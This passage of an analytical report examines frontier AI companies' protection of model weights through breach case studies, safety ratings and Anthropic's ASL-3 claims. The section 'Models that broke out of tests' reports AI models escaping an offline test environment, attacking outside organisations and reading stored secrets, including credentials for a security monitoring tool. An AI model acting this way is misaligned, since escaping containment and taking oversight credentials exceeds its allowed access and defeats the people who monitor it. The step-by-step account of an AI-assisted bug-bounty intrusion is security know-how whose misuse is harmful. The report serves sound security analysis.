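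| Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview | From 7 April 2026 | The running model | A news report | 14 days | OC1, helped by a contractor's access |
| Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI | July 2026 | Private source code | A news report, after the researchers told OpenAI | About eight weeks | Roughly OC2 |

### Allegations of stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have emerged since. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to state hackers. According to Faisal, the reviews the newspaper cited warned of what could happen if someone stole the companies' models, but did not report that anyone had.

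Several people, including Ladish and the Harris brothers, have nevertheless said that thefts have probably happened. More recently, after the chat group got into Mythos Preview, David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, said that "it's already been breached by China" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). He inferred this from how easily the group had got in and offered no evidence of a Chinese breach. He may also have meant that China could use the model, which wouldn't require a copy of the weights.

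The White House has accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. That is not an allegation of weight theft. The early leaks of Llama and Miqu did involve weights, but those weights were not closely guarded.

All the break-ins and lapses in the table happened at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Meta and xAI may disclose less or fail to notice intruders, so their absence from the table, like their former employees' silence, is no reason to think they guard their weights better.

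### A hacker in OpenAI's messages

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to two people cited in a New York Times article reprinted by The Star. Executives told staff about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023, and the Times made it public in July 2024.

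The executives had kept the incident private because the hacker took no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, so they didn't consider the incident a national security threat and didn't tell the FBI. If they were right, the attacker was probably at OC1 or OC2, since one person without backing rarely has the time and money of a criminal syndicate. But the company reached its own conclusion about who the hacker was, and law enforcement didn't test it.

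The incident is evidence that OpenAI's messaging was poorly protected against such a person in early 2023. It is much weaker evidence about the security of the weights, because barriers between the messaging and model systems may have stopped the hacker, or the hacker may never have tried to cross them. If the flaws that Saunders described to the Senate were present in early 2023, a hacker with an engineer's account might have gone much further than this one did.

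Stolen messages can also help with a later theft. Staff may mention in a chat which servers hold a model or who administers them, and some people paste in passwords. Nobody has said publicly whether the stolen discussions contained such information.

### The engineer who copied Google's chip secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres where the company trains AI models. According to the first indictment, which the US Department of Justice announced in March 2024, he copied trade secrets to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

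Prosecutors alleged in 2024 that the defendant took more than 500 files, and a year later they raised the count to more than 1,000, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The department's descriptions of the stolen secrets do not mention model weights.

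Google had software to detect suspicious file transfers. Jones reported for The Register that Ding allegedly got past it by pasting the contents of source files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading those. Google did not learn of the copying until December 2023, about a year and a half after it began.

By then Ding had been chief executive of his own AI company in China for months. Google discovered late in 2023 that he had presented himself in that role at an investor conference in Beijing, according to the indictment quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Google's security staff also found footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google office on three days in December, which made Ding appear to be at work while he was in China. Less than two weeks before he resigned that month, he downloaded the stolen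 files to his own computer, according to the trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, but he left the theft convictions in place (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less one day, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business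 network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Now that the August ruling has removed the espionage convictions, the case is one of an insider with real access and his own business plans, which RAND counts as OC3. It no longer looks like an example of what a foreign state can do. Ding's lawyers had gone further, telling the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

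The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This makes the case more worrying for Google, because its insider-threat programme missed the theft for a year and a half and would probably also miss a more careful thief.

But Ding's method would have been too slow to steal weights. If each of his 1,000 files was one megabyte, he moved about a gigabyte in just under a year. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would have taken him about 950 years. A weight thief has to move far more data than Ding did, so a company is much more likely to notice the theft if it monitors the servers where the weights are stored.

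SL3 requires an effective way to spot a disloyal engineer, and the theft shows that Google lacked one in 2022 and 2023. It doesn't prove that the protection of Google's weights was below SL3. Dean's guess that Google might be at level 3 referred to December 2024, a year after the company discovered Ding's theft, so Google could have fixed the problem by then.

### Three lapses at Anthropic

In March 2026, Anthropic misconfigured the software that publishes material on its website, leaving details of its unannounced Mythos model in a publicly accessible database. Fortune used those details to break the news of the model. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming application, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

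Neither mistake involved a break-in. The database held information about Mythos, and the code belonged to an application that sends requests to Claude, so copying both would not have given anyone a model. The two lapses are evidence that Anthropic was careless about what it made public. The same carelessness could expose weights if, for example, an engineer left an extra copy in storage with the wrong permissions, but nothing suggests that this happened.

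The third lapse was more serious. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would let a limited group of companies use Mythos Preview, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum started using the model that day and were still using it regularly two weeks later. There is little doubt that the group got in, because Bloomberg's source supported this account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

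One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic and already had some access. The group still had to find the model, and it guessed the address from what it knew of Anthropic's earlier practices. That knowledge came from data that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train their models. Quiroz-Gutierrez, who summarised Bloomberg's findings, reported that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks.

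Anthropic said it was investigating "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to The Standard's *Anthropics Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* (2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems. This is plausible because the group used the model much as a customer would, by sending it requests. The group could collect answers while it had access, but it couldn't run Mythos on its own computers, remove the model's safeguards or keep using it after Anthropic ended that access.

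Apart from the contractor's access, the attack required little more than a good guess, which puts it near the bottom of RAND's scale. That is embarrassing for a company that had announced protections against non-state attackers eleven months earlier, although those protections covered weights and misuse. The incident is evidence about how Anthropic controlled who could use a restricted model, not about weight storage or the barriers around it.

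Lindner thought such a leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had given access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and he estimated that thousands of people there could probably use the model. A company that wants to sell a model, or even test it widely, has to let many people use it, but it can do that without letting many people read the weights. We can therefore infer little from the incident about how many people could have stolen Mythos's weights.

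The suppliers' role is more relevant. Anthropic also relies on outside data centres, and if one of them controlled its staff's access as poorly as this contractor apparently did, the weights themselves could be at risk. SL3 has to cover everyone who can access the weights, including other companies' employees.

### Three researchers in OpenAI's code

The break-in that came closest to a frontier developer's technical core happened in July 2026, and the people who carried it out were trying to help. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini work for Hacktron AI, a small security company. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws. 张, in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库*, a Chinese summary of The Wall Street Journal's investigation, describes how they did it:

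1. On 23 July they found a flaw in the way Discourse, the service that hosts OpenAI's public discussion forum, handles image files.
2. They asked a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, available only to approved security professionals, to write an attack that used the flaw. It failed.
3. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening. The next day, Claude found a way to make the attack work.
4. The attack let the researchers into the forum's server, where they collected login tokens, the long strings of characters that prove to a website that a user has already signed in.
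5. To their surprise, the tokens also worked on ChatGPT. Some belonged to OpenAI employees, whose accounts had a connection to the company's private code on GitHub, a service for storing software.

The researchers used ChatGPT to read files in OpenAI's main code repository, which the company calls the Monorepo. To prove their access, they proposed adding Hacktron's name to a documentation file, a change that OpenAI did not accept. They later stopped reading when they realised that the material might be sensitive.

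Discourse learned of the flaw on 25 July and fixed it that day. OpenAI fixed the problems on its side, cancelled the affected tokens and paid the team $6,500, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). The Wall Street Journal made the break-in public on 17 September.

OpenAI said its review had found only limited reading of code changes and of information about its private repositories. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the Monorepo holds OpenAI's most important algorithmic secrets, including methods that make its models faster and more efficient. They said it did not contain model weights. Both accounts could be true, since the researchers may have opened a few files in a repository that contained much more.

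Hacktron's team spent less than $3,000 on AI use, according to *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026). The team had three people, while RAND's OC2 attacker works alone, but it spent under a third of the OC2 budget and got in within days. A company at SL2 should be able to stop most attacks of this kind, so OpenAI's protection of its code did not meet that standard in July 2026, at least against this attack. OpenAI may have protected its weights better than its code.

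A real thief might have found the attack harder, because the researchers had a version of Claude that Anthropic reserves for vetted professionals. But criminals can buy access to similarly enhanced accounts for as little as $800, according to figures from the security company ThreatDown that 张 cites. A real thief also would not have stopped at the first sensitive file.

The timing also exposes a weakness in RAND's scale, which classes attackers by their number, skill and budget. The Hacktron team couldn't get its attack to work on 23 July but could on 24 July. It had the same people and roughly the same budget on both days, but the AI model had changed. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, said that until 2025 only a few thousand experts could find flaws like this one, and that AI agents were spreading the ability to less skilled people.

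One possible route from the code to the weights is to add a few harmful lines to software that runs on the servers holding the weights, so that it copies them or lets an attacker in. Hacktron showed that an outsider could propose a change to OpenAI's code, but a thief would also have needed OpenAI to accept the change, and the company didn't accept even a harmless one. The code could also help a thief indirectly, by revealing how OpenAI's systems fit together and where they are weak.

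OpenAI responded as though the problem extended beyond one forum. After the break-in and the Hugging Face attack, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work. In September it published a new policy on disclosing incidents and disclosed some it had previously kept to itself. Greg Brockman, its president, said that a security review had found several serious problems and that OpenAI had fixed them.

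### Models that broke out of tests

In a separate group of 2026 cases, the intruder was an AI model under test. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. The models had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be offline, and OpenAI's staff did not know for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026). CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases. These incidents are evidence about how well the companies isolate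 their tests. They don't show that a thief could get in from outside, and none of the companies has said that weights left its systems. However, OpenAI's models also broke into the company's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios. A human intruder who gained control of the same test machine might have been able to do the same.

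### How far the intruders were from the weights

To steal a frontier model, an intruder has to find the weights, gain read access to them, and send out about a terabyte of data or more without being stopped. No one in these incidents is known to have gained that access. The incidents therefore can't show that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would have failed to stop a weight theft, and they are compatible with the ratings in the December 2026 reviews.

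The disclosed incidents cast doubt on some of the protections that SL3 depends on. At Google, an insider went unnoticed for too long. At Anthropic, a contractor's access was enough to let outsiders reach a restricted model, and at OpenAI, a login from a public forum made it possible to reach private code. A company at SL3 should have a second, independent defence for its weights in case one of these protections fails. The incidents don't show whether the companies had one, because nobody got far enough to test it.

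The companies were also slow to notice, which is a further reason for concern. Google took about a year and a half to discover Ding's copying. Two weeks after the Mythos group got in, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access, which suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the company had not discovered the group on its own. A one-terabyte file can be copied in two weeks at about 6.6 megabits per second, roughly the speed of one high-definition video stream. A company that limits and monitors traffic from its weight servers might catch such a transfer on the first day, even if it watches a contractor's systems much less closely.

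The public cases probably make the companies look slower to catch intruders than they usually are, because an intruder caught within minutes seldom makes the news, while one who stays for a year may end up in court.

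## How do independent safety ratings score weight security?

Several groups rate AI companies on safety, and some of them score weight security, though the best-known rating does not. None of the raters has examined a company's systems, so no rating shows how hard it would be to steal a company's weights. Depending on the rating, a security score reflects what a company has disclosed, what it has promised, or how far it has prepared for attacks by the strongest states.

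*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for published evidence that companies had kept promises made from 2023 onwards. AI Lab Watch (2025) was a scorecard that the analyst Zach Stein-Perlman ran on his own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' safety policies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, asks a panel of experts to grade companies twice a year for its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

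| Rating | Date | What the security score measures | Share of overall score | Security scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Evidence to December 2024 | Published evidence of three measures | 10% | 0% to 67% for frontier developers |
| AI Lab Watch | July 2025 | Preparation to stop the most capable states | 12% | 0% to 5% |
| Stelling and colleagues | December 2025 | Promised levels of protection, and descriptions of measures | About 6% | 0% to 74% |
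| Future of Life Institute | Evidence to June 2026 | Nothing directly | None fixed | None |

### Scoring what companies disclose

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple signed in 2024. One commitment was to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of them about weights:

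- The company keeps and uses its weights in a suitably secure environment.
- It has a programme to detect insider threats.
- It limits access to people whose jobs require it.

A company earned a mark if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had the measure. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scoring decisions, and the whole team discussed the rest. Of the eight commitments, weight security had the lowest average score.

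The paper gives that average as 17% in the abstract, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but as 23% in the results table, with ten at zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has all three marks in the table and none in the abstract. Elsewhere, the researchers write that no company earned full marks, which fits the abstract.

Neither average describes frontier developers well, because both include Adobe, Salesforce and Scale AI, which all scored zero and which few people would call frontier developers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum earned 8 of their 18 possible marks, or 44%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two each, Google and Amazon got one each, and Meta got none.

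This method can miss evidence of security weaknesses, as OpenAI's marks show. OpenAI earned them by stating that it had a secure research environment and controlled who had access. Saunders testified in the Senate that hundreds of engineers could at times have got around those controls, but this could not lower the score because Wang and colleagues used only what companies had deliberately published about themselves. They considered this fairer because it lets each company control its own score.

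The method can also be too harsh. OpenAI got no mark for detecting insider threats, although it has employed an insider risk team. If that team existed by the end of 2024, OpenAI lost the mark only because the researchers found no published description of it. Google also got zero because of missing documents, not because it failed to notice Linwei Ding's copying.

Wang and colleagues accepted that a company could weaken its security by revealing everything about it, but argued that companies could still say more because at least one company had disclosed each of the three measures. Their argument is reasonable for such general facts. An attacker learns little from hearing that a company has an insider-threat programme, and would learn much more from hearing how it chooses which file transfers to investigate.

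### Scoring what companies promise

SaferAI grades companies' frontier safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve frameworks, scoring each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

The raters call security "containment" and score it mainly through two groups of criteria. The first, worth about 1.7% of the overall score, covers whether a company has defined how much protection its models will need as they become more dangerous. The second, worth about 4.4%, covers how precisely the company describes its security measures and whether it has shown that they would be enough.

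Amazon scored highest for describing its security measures, with 74%. Nearly three pages of its framework describe them, naming the encryption standard it uses and a certified service for managing keys. Amazon also uses mathematical proofs, known as formal methods, to check some of its protections. These are strengths, but RAND already lists encryption for SL2, and a detailed account of it doesn't show whether Amazon could stop a bribed engineer. Amazon scored only 25% for defining how much protection its models would need.

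Google DeepMind's scores showed nearly the reverse pattern. It scored 63% for defining the protection it would need, the highest of the twelve, because its framework matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels and explains each match. It scored only 25% for describing how it would reach those levels.

OpenAI scored 40% for its measures. It scored 5% for its targets because it didn't state how much security would be sufficient. Anthropic also scored 40% for its measures. Its framework described them in detail for ASL-2, from suppliers to offices, but gave only broad outcomes for ASL-3. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had reached ASL-3, so the most detailed part of its framework described a level it had already passed.

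xAI got 0% for its measures after writing only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". This is a fair score for the document, but it would be the same whether xAI had excellent security or almost none.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices could score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents. They check whether a framework contains a commitment without judging how good it is, so a company could get credit for promising an audit and then hire an unqualified auditor. They also don't check whether a company keeps its promises. They note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results.

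The scores for outside verification of security are more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest score, 25%. Companies have little reason to hide a commitment to an outside audit, even if they keep the findings secret, so the lack of such a commitment in a framework is better evidence of a real gap than the lack of a description of network defences.

SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 came third overall and scored 90%, the highest of the twelve companies, for describing in words the protection its models would need. The researchers disclose this connection and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

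SaferAI's first edition of its ratings, in October 2024, used all of a company's public documents, including research papers. SaferAI later narrowed the evidence to frameworks, partly because some companies publish much more than others. A change in a company's score between those editions may therefore reflect the new method. In 2025 SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google had scored comparatively low, despite some good safety research, because it made few solid commitments in its policies. SaferAI most recently updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

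The grading of published policies goes back at least to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Wang and colleagues report that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored companies' policies against the British government's recommendations. One of the government's topics was protecting weights, which Anthropic addressed in *Security controls including securing model weights*. That review is now mainly of historical interest because it appeared before RAND published its full scale, and the companies have since replaced both their policies and their models.

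### Scoring preparation for the strongest states

AI Lab Watch set a much harder test. In its category "Prep for extreme security", it assessed whether companies were preparing to have strong enough security by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Their weights and code would need to be protected even from top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, which corresponds to SL5 on RAND's scale.

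On 13 July 2025, Google DeepMind scored 5% in this category and Anthropic scored 3%. OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 0%.

These scores measure only preparation for a later and much stronger threat, not present security. A company could have excellent defences against criminals and still get 0%.

The category made up 12% of the overall score, so security could have changed the ranking if any company had done well. Google DeepMind's 5% in the category added only 0.6 percentage points to its overall score of 21%. Full marks would have raised that score to about 32%, above Anthropic's 27%. Anthropic led mostly because of its risk assessments and its support for safety research.

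Stein-Perlman called the scorecard's scores and weightings "largely judgment calls". When he relaunched it in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers", though he thought they were much better than nothing, and that he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 37%, 50% or 100% would mean. For security, 100% presumably means full preparation for SL5, but it is hard to say what a company at 5% has done that one at 0% has not.

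Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025 without changing the security scores, so they don't reflect anything the companies did in 2026, including the measures toward SL4 that Anthropic reported that February.

| Company | Published evidence, to December 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Preparation for the strongest states, July 2025 (AI Lab Watch) | Promised protection, December 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Description of measures, December 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) |
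|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 67% | 3% | 30% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 5% | 63% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 67% | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| Amazon | 33% | Not rated | 25% | 74% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 38% | 10% |
| xAI | Not rated | 0% | 13% | 0% |

The other five companies in SaferAI's study scored between 5% and 45% for promised protection and between 0% and 34% for their measures.

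The four columns rank the companies in quite different orders, so they probably don't all measure how well companies protect their weights. Google comes first in two columns and behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in the other two. Amazon has the best description of its measures but only one of the three marks for published evidence.

Google's position in the ratings also differs from what some analysts believe. Dean thought Google might be a level ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2024. Wang and colleagues, who stopped collecting evidence that month, gave Google half the score of those two companies. A reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's 2024 launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, said Google had better security than OpenAI and Anthropic and much more experience protecting assets. The reader mentioned hardware login keys, which Google used and other places did not reliably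 use.

Stein-Perlman agreed, but replied that it was "hard to capture the quality of labs' security with objective criteria" from public information. He asked for suggestions of criteria that would reflect Google's strengths. The belief that Google is ahead is only an impression, so it can't prove the disclosure scores wrong, but it shows that a rater can think a company's security is better than his own criteria can measure.

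### Why the best-known rating leaves weights out

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. None of the indicators measures weight protection. The institute says it cannot assess practices such as investment in protecting weights because companies rarely disclose this information. It chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies.

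This is better than inventing a score, but the index leaves out a subject the institute calls critical. The institute instead looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a different question, since a company can carefully test whether its model could hack a bank and still store that model's weights badly.

The index covers weight security indirectly, through an indicator called "Risk Treatment". This indicator measures whether companies have a full set of safeguards, including containment, protections against misuse, and evidence that a model will behave safely. It is one of four safety framework indicators, all of which follow SaferAI's structure. SaferAI also supplied evidence, although the institute's own panel assigned the grades. The index's limited information about security therefore again comes mainly from companies' promises, and it does not independently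 confirm SaferAI's findings.

Seven experts reviewed the evidence, each grading the areas that matched their expertise. They could weight the indicators within an area as they liked, so security has no fixed share of the overall grade, which averages six areas. If a reviewer gave equal weight to the four indicators on safety frameworks, and to the three kinds of safeguard within the Risk Treatment indicator, then containment, one of those three, would make up 1/72 of the overall grade. Going from the worst possible containment to the best would raise a company's grade by about 0.06 points on a scale of 0 to 4.3.

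| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, about six times that whole range. The institute attributes the lead to Anthropic's transparency, safety framework, technical research and governance. It explains xAI's low grade by citing a lack of evidence for a meaningful safety team and large gaps in the company's tests of dangerous capabilities. A company with weak defences against theft could still get a perfect grade if it did everything else well.

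The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the index does not cover Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI or the disclosures that summer about models escaping from tests.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched an "AI Security Leaderboard" in July 2026. Despite its name, it measures only resistance to misuse through the developer's own service. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find prompts that reliably get a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. That resistance doesn't stop a thief who has the weights from misusing the model, and a high place on the leaderboard is no evidence that the weights are safe.

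### How a well-defended company can score badly

An invented example shows how far disclosure and protection can come apart. Northgate and Brightwell each have one frontier model. At Northgate, ten people can copy the weights, and a skilled outside red team has spent three months trying to reach them and failed. Northgate says publicly only that it is committed to protecting its weights. At Brightwell, 500 researchers can copy the weights, and no outsider has tested the defences, but the company has published a long and accurate security policy. A rater scores both from public documents:

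| Question | Points available | Northgate | Brightwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the company committed to protecting its weights? | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Has it named the attackers it wants to stop? | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Has it described its technical measures in detail? | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Has it described a programme against insider threats? | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Has it published the result of an outside test? | 20 | 0 | 0 |
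| **Total** | **100** | **10** | **80** |

If each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 1% at Northgate and 39% at Brightwell, so Northgate is far safer from insider leaks despite its much lower score.

A change in a rating from one year to the next may show only that a company has rewritten its policy. Northgate, for example, could raise its score from 10 to 100 by publishing what it already does, including the red team's result. A real change in security can also leave a score the same, as Brightwell would still score 80 if it cut the number of people with access from 500 to ten without telling anyone.

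Disclosure still has some value as evidence because publishing false claims carries risks. Employees can contradict detailed claims, and California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. These risks don't address Brightwell's problem, since everything Brightwell published was true. A high score is therefore modest evidence that a company has certain measures, while a low score may reflect either weak security or a preference for secrecy.

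### Companies that publish their weights

Ratings of weight security are hard to apply to a company that publishes its weights. Raters still have to give the company a score, even though anyone can download the weights without stealing them.

Wang and colleagues were inconsistent in how they scored companies that a commitment didn't fit. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks on the White House commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images so that people could recognise them, because it didn't apply to them. On weight security, companies got zero if the researchers found no evidence of protection, even if they barely developed models or had published their main model's weights. The researchers acknowledged that weight security was a poor fit for companies that largely do not develop models, and recommended that future commitments depend on a company's role.

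The choice matters most for Meta, whose flagship Llama models were available to download. If Meta had received full marks for weight security because the commitment didn't apply, its overall score would have risen from 67% to 77%, the same as Google's. Zero is still defensible, because Meta had also promised to protect its unreleased weights and had not shown how it did so. A company has to keep a model secure while deciding whether to publish it.

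AI Lab Watch gave Meta and DeepSeek the same 0% as OpenAI, although OpenAI keeps the weights of its best models secret. The score may be accurate for all three as a measure of preparation for SL5, but it doesn't distinguish between a company that has failed to prepare security for its secret weights and one that has few secret weights to protect.

SaferAI avoided part of the problem by grading only companies with published frameworks. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write frameworks but had not published any, while DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made that promise nor published a framework. Meta had published one, and it scored 38% for promised protection, partly because it promised to let only a small number of experts access the most dangerous models. This protection would apply to models that Meta had decided not to release.

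The Future of Life Institute grades all of these companies, and publishing weights can lower their grades in another way. One indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A developer can prevent this on its own servers but has much less control once people have downloaded the model. The index therefore treats open weights as a misuse problem, and it has no separate score for how well companies guard the models they don't release.

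A fairer rating would mark weight security as not applicable to models whose weights are published and score the protection of unreleased models separately. Raters would still depend on what each company chose to reveal about that protection.

### The companies' objections

Google DeepMind objected to the ratings published in 2025. A spokesperson told TIME that the reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts" and that the company's approach to safety and security went well beyond what they captured.

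This is almost certainly true of weight security. No company publishes everything it does to stop thieves, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies that have good practices but publish few documents. But in the passage TIME quoted, the spokesperson didn't name any measure that the raters had missed. SaferAI also has a partial answer. It designed its criteria around practices that it thinks companies should document publicly, so by its standard a company that fails to inform the public should score low even if its security is good.

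Companies have also judged their own compliance more favorably than the researchers did. Eight of the companies that signed the White House commitments published material about how they were meeting them, but Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed that it was enough. They quote an unproven statement about "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models" as an example of a vague claim. It is vague because a company could truthfully write it after hiring one more security engineer.

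The Future of Life Institute sent a 35-question survey to all nine companies in April 2026, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. But the institute publishes the replies in full, so a company cannot use the survey to explain defences it wants to keep secret from attackers.

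## Do developers' claims to have reached higher security tiers hold up?

Anthropic has claimed since May 2025 that its weights are well protected against criminals. This may be true, but the claim doesn't cover the employees best placed to steal the weights. In summer 2025 Google DeepMind claimed only SL2, which a leading critic found easy to believe. xAI claimed much stronger security without publishing evidence, and OpenAI called its security sufficient without saying what kind of attacker it could stop. No outsider appears to have tested any of these claims and published the result.

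Developers began claiming higher security tiers because their models had become more dangerous. As Stein-Perlman explained in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, developers had argued until spring 2025 that their models couldn't give much help with biological weapons. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their best models might help extremists make such weapons. Their case for safety now depended on blocking dangerous answers and keeping the weights away from extremists.

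Stein-Perlman thought SL3 was about right for the models of that time, because criminals who stole the weights might publish them. Real assurance would take SL5, but he didn't think even a safety-focused company should bear that cost alone while less careful rivals rushed ahead.

### What Anthropic claimed in May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorts safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), which get stricter as models become more capable of causing a catastrophe. The ASL-3 Security Standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic announced that it had met this standard. It hadn't established that the model needed ASL-3, but it couldn't rule this out.

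The standard resembles RAND's SL3 in name, but it covers a different set of attackers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force at the time, drew the line as follows:

| Covered by ASL-3 | Excluded from ASL-3 |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days |
| Corporate espionage teams | Employees whom a state has compromised |
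| State hackers using broad, untargeted techniques | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Employees without access to systems that process weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders with real access as well as criminal syndicates, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a selection of more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved programs. Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and the company has planted decoys to expose intruders.

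Anthropic considered its limits on outgoing data the most experimental of these controls. They rely on the weights being very large. A long answer from Claude might take up four kilobytes, so a group of servers sending a million such answers a day would take 250 days to send one terabyte, the size of a large model's weights. If Anthropic kept the limit close to those servers' normal traffic, a thief would have to copy the weights very slowly or cause a noticeable rise in traffic. But in May 2025 the limits were only "preliminary", and Anthropic expected to need time to lower them enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

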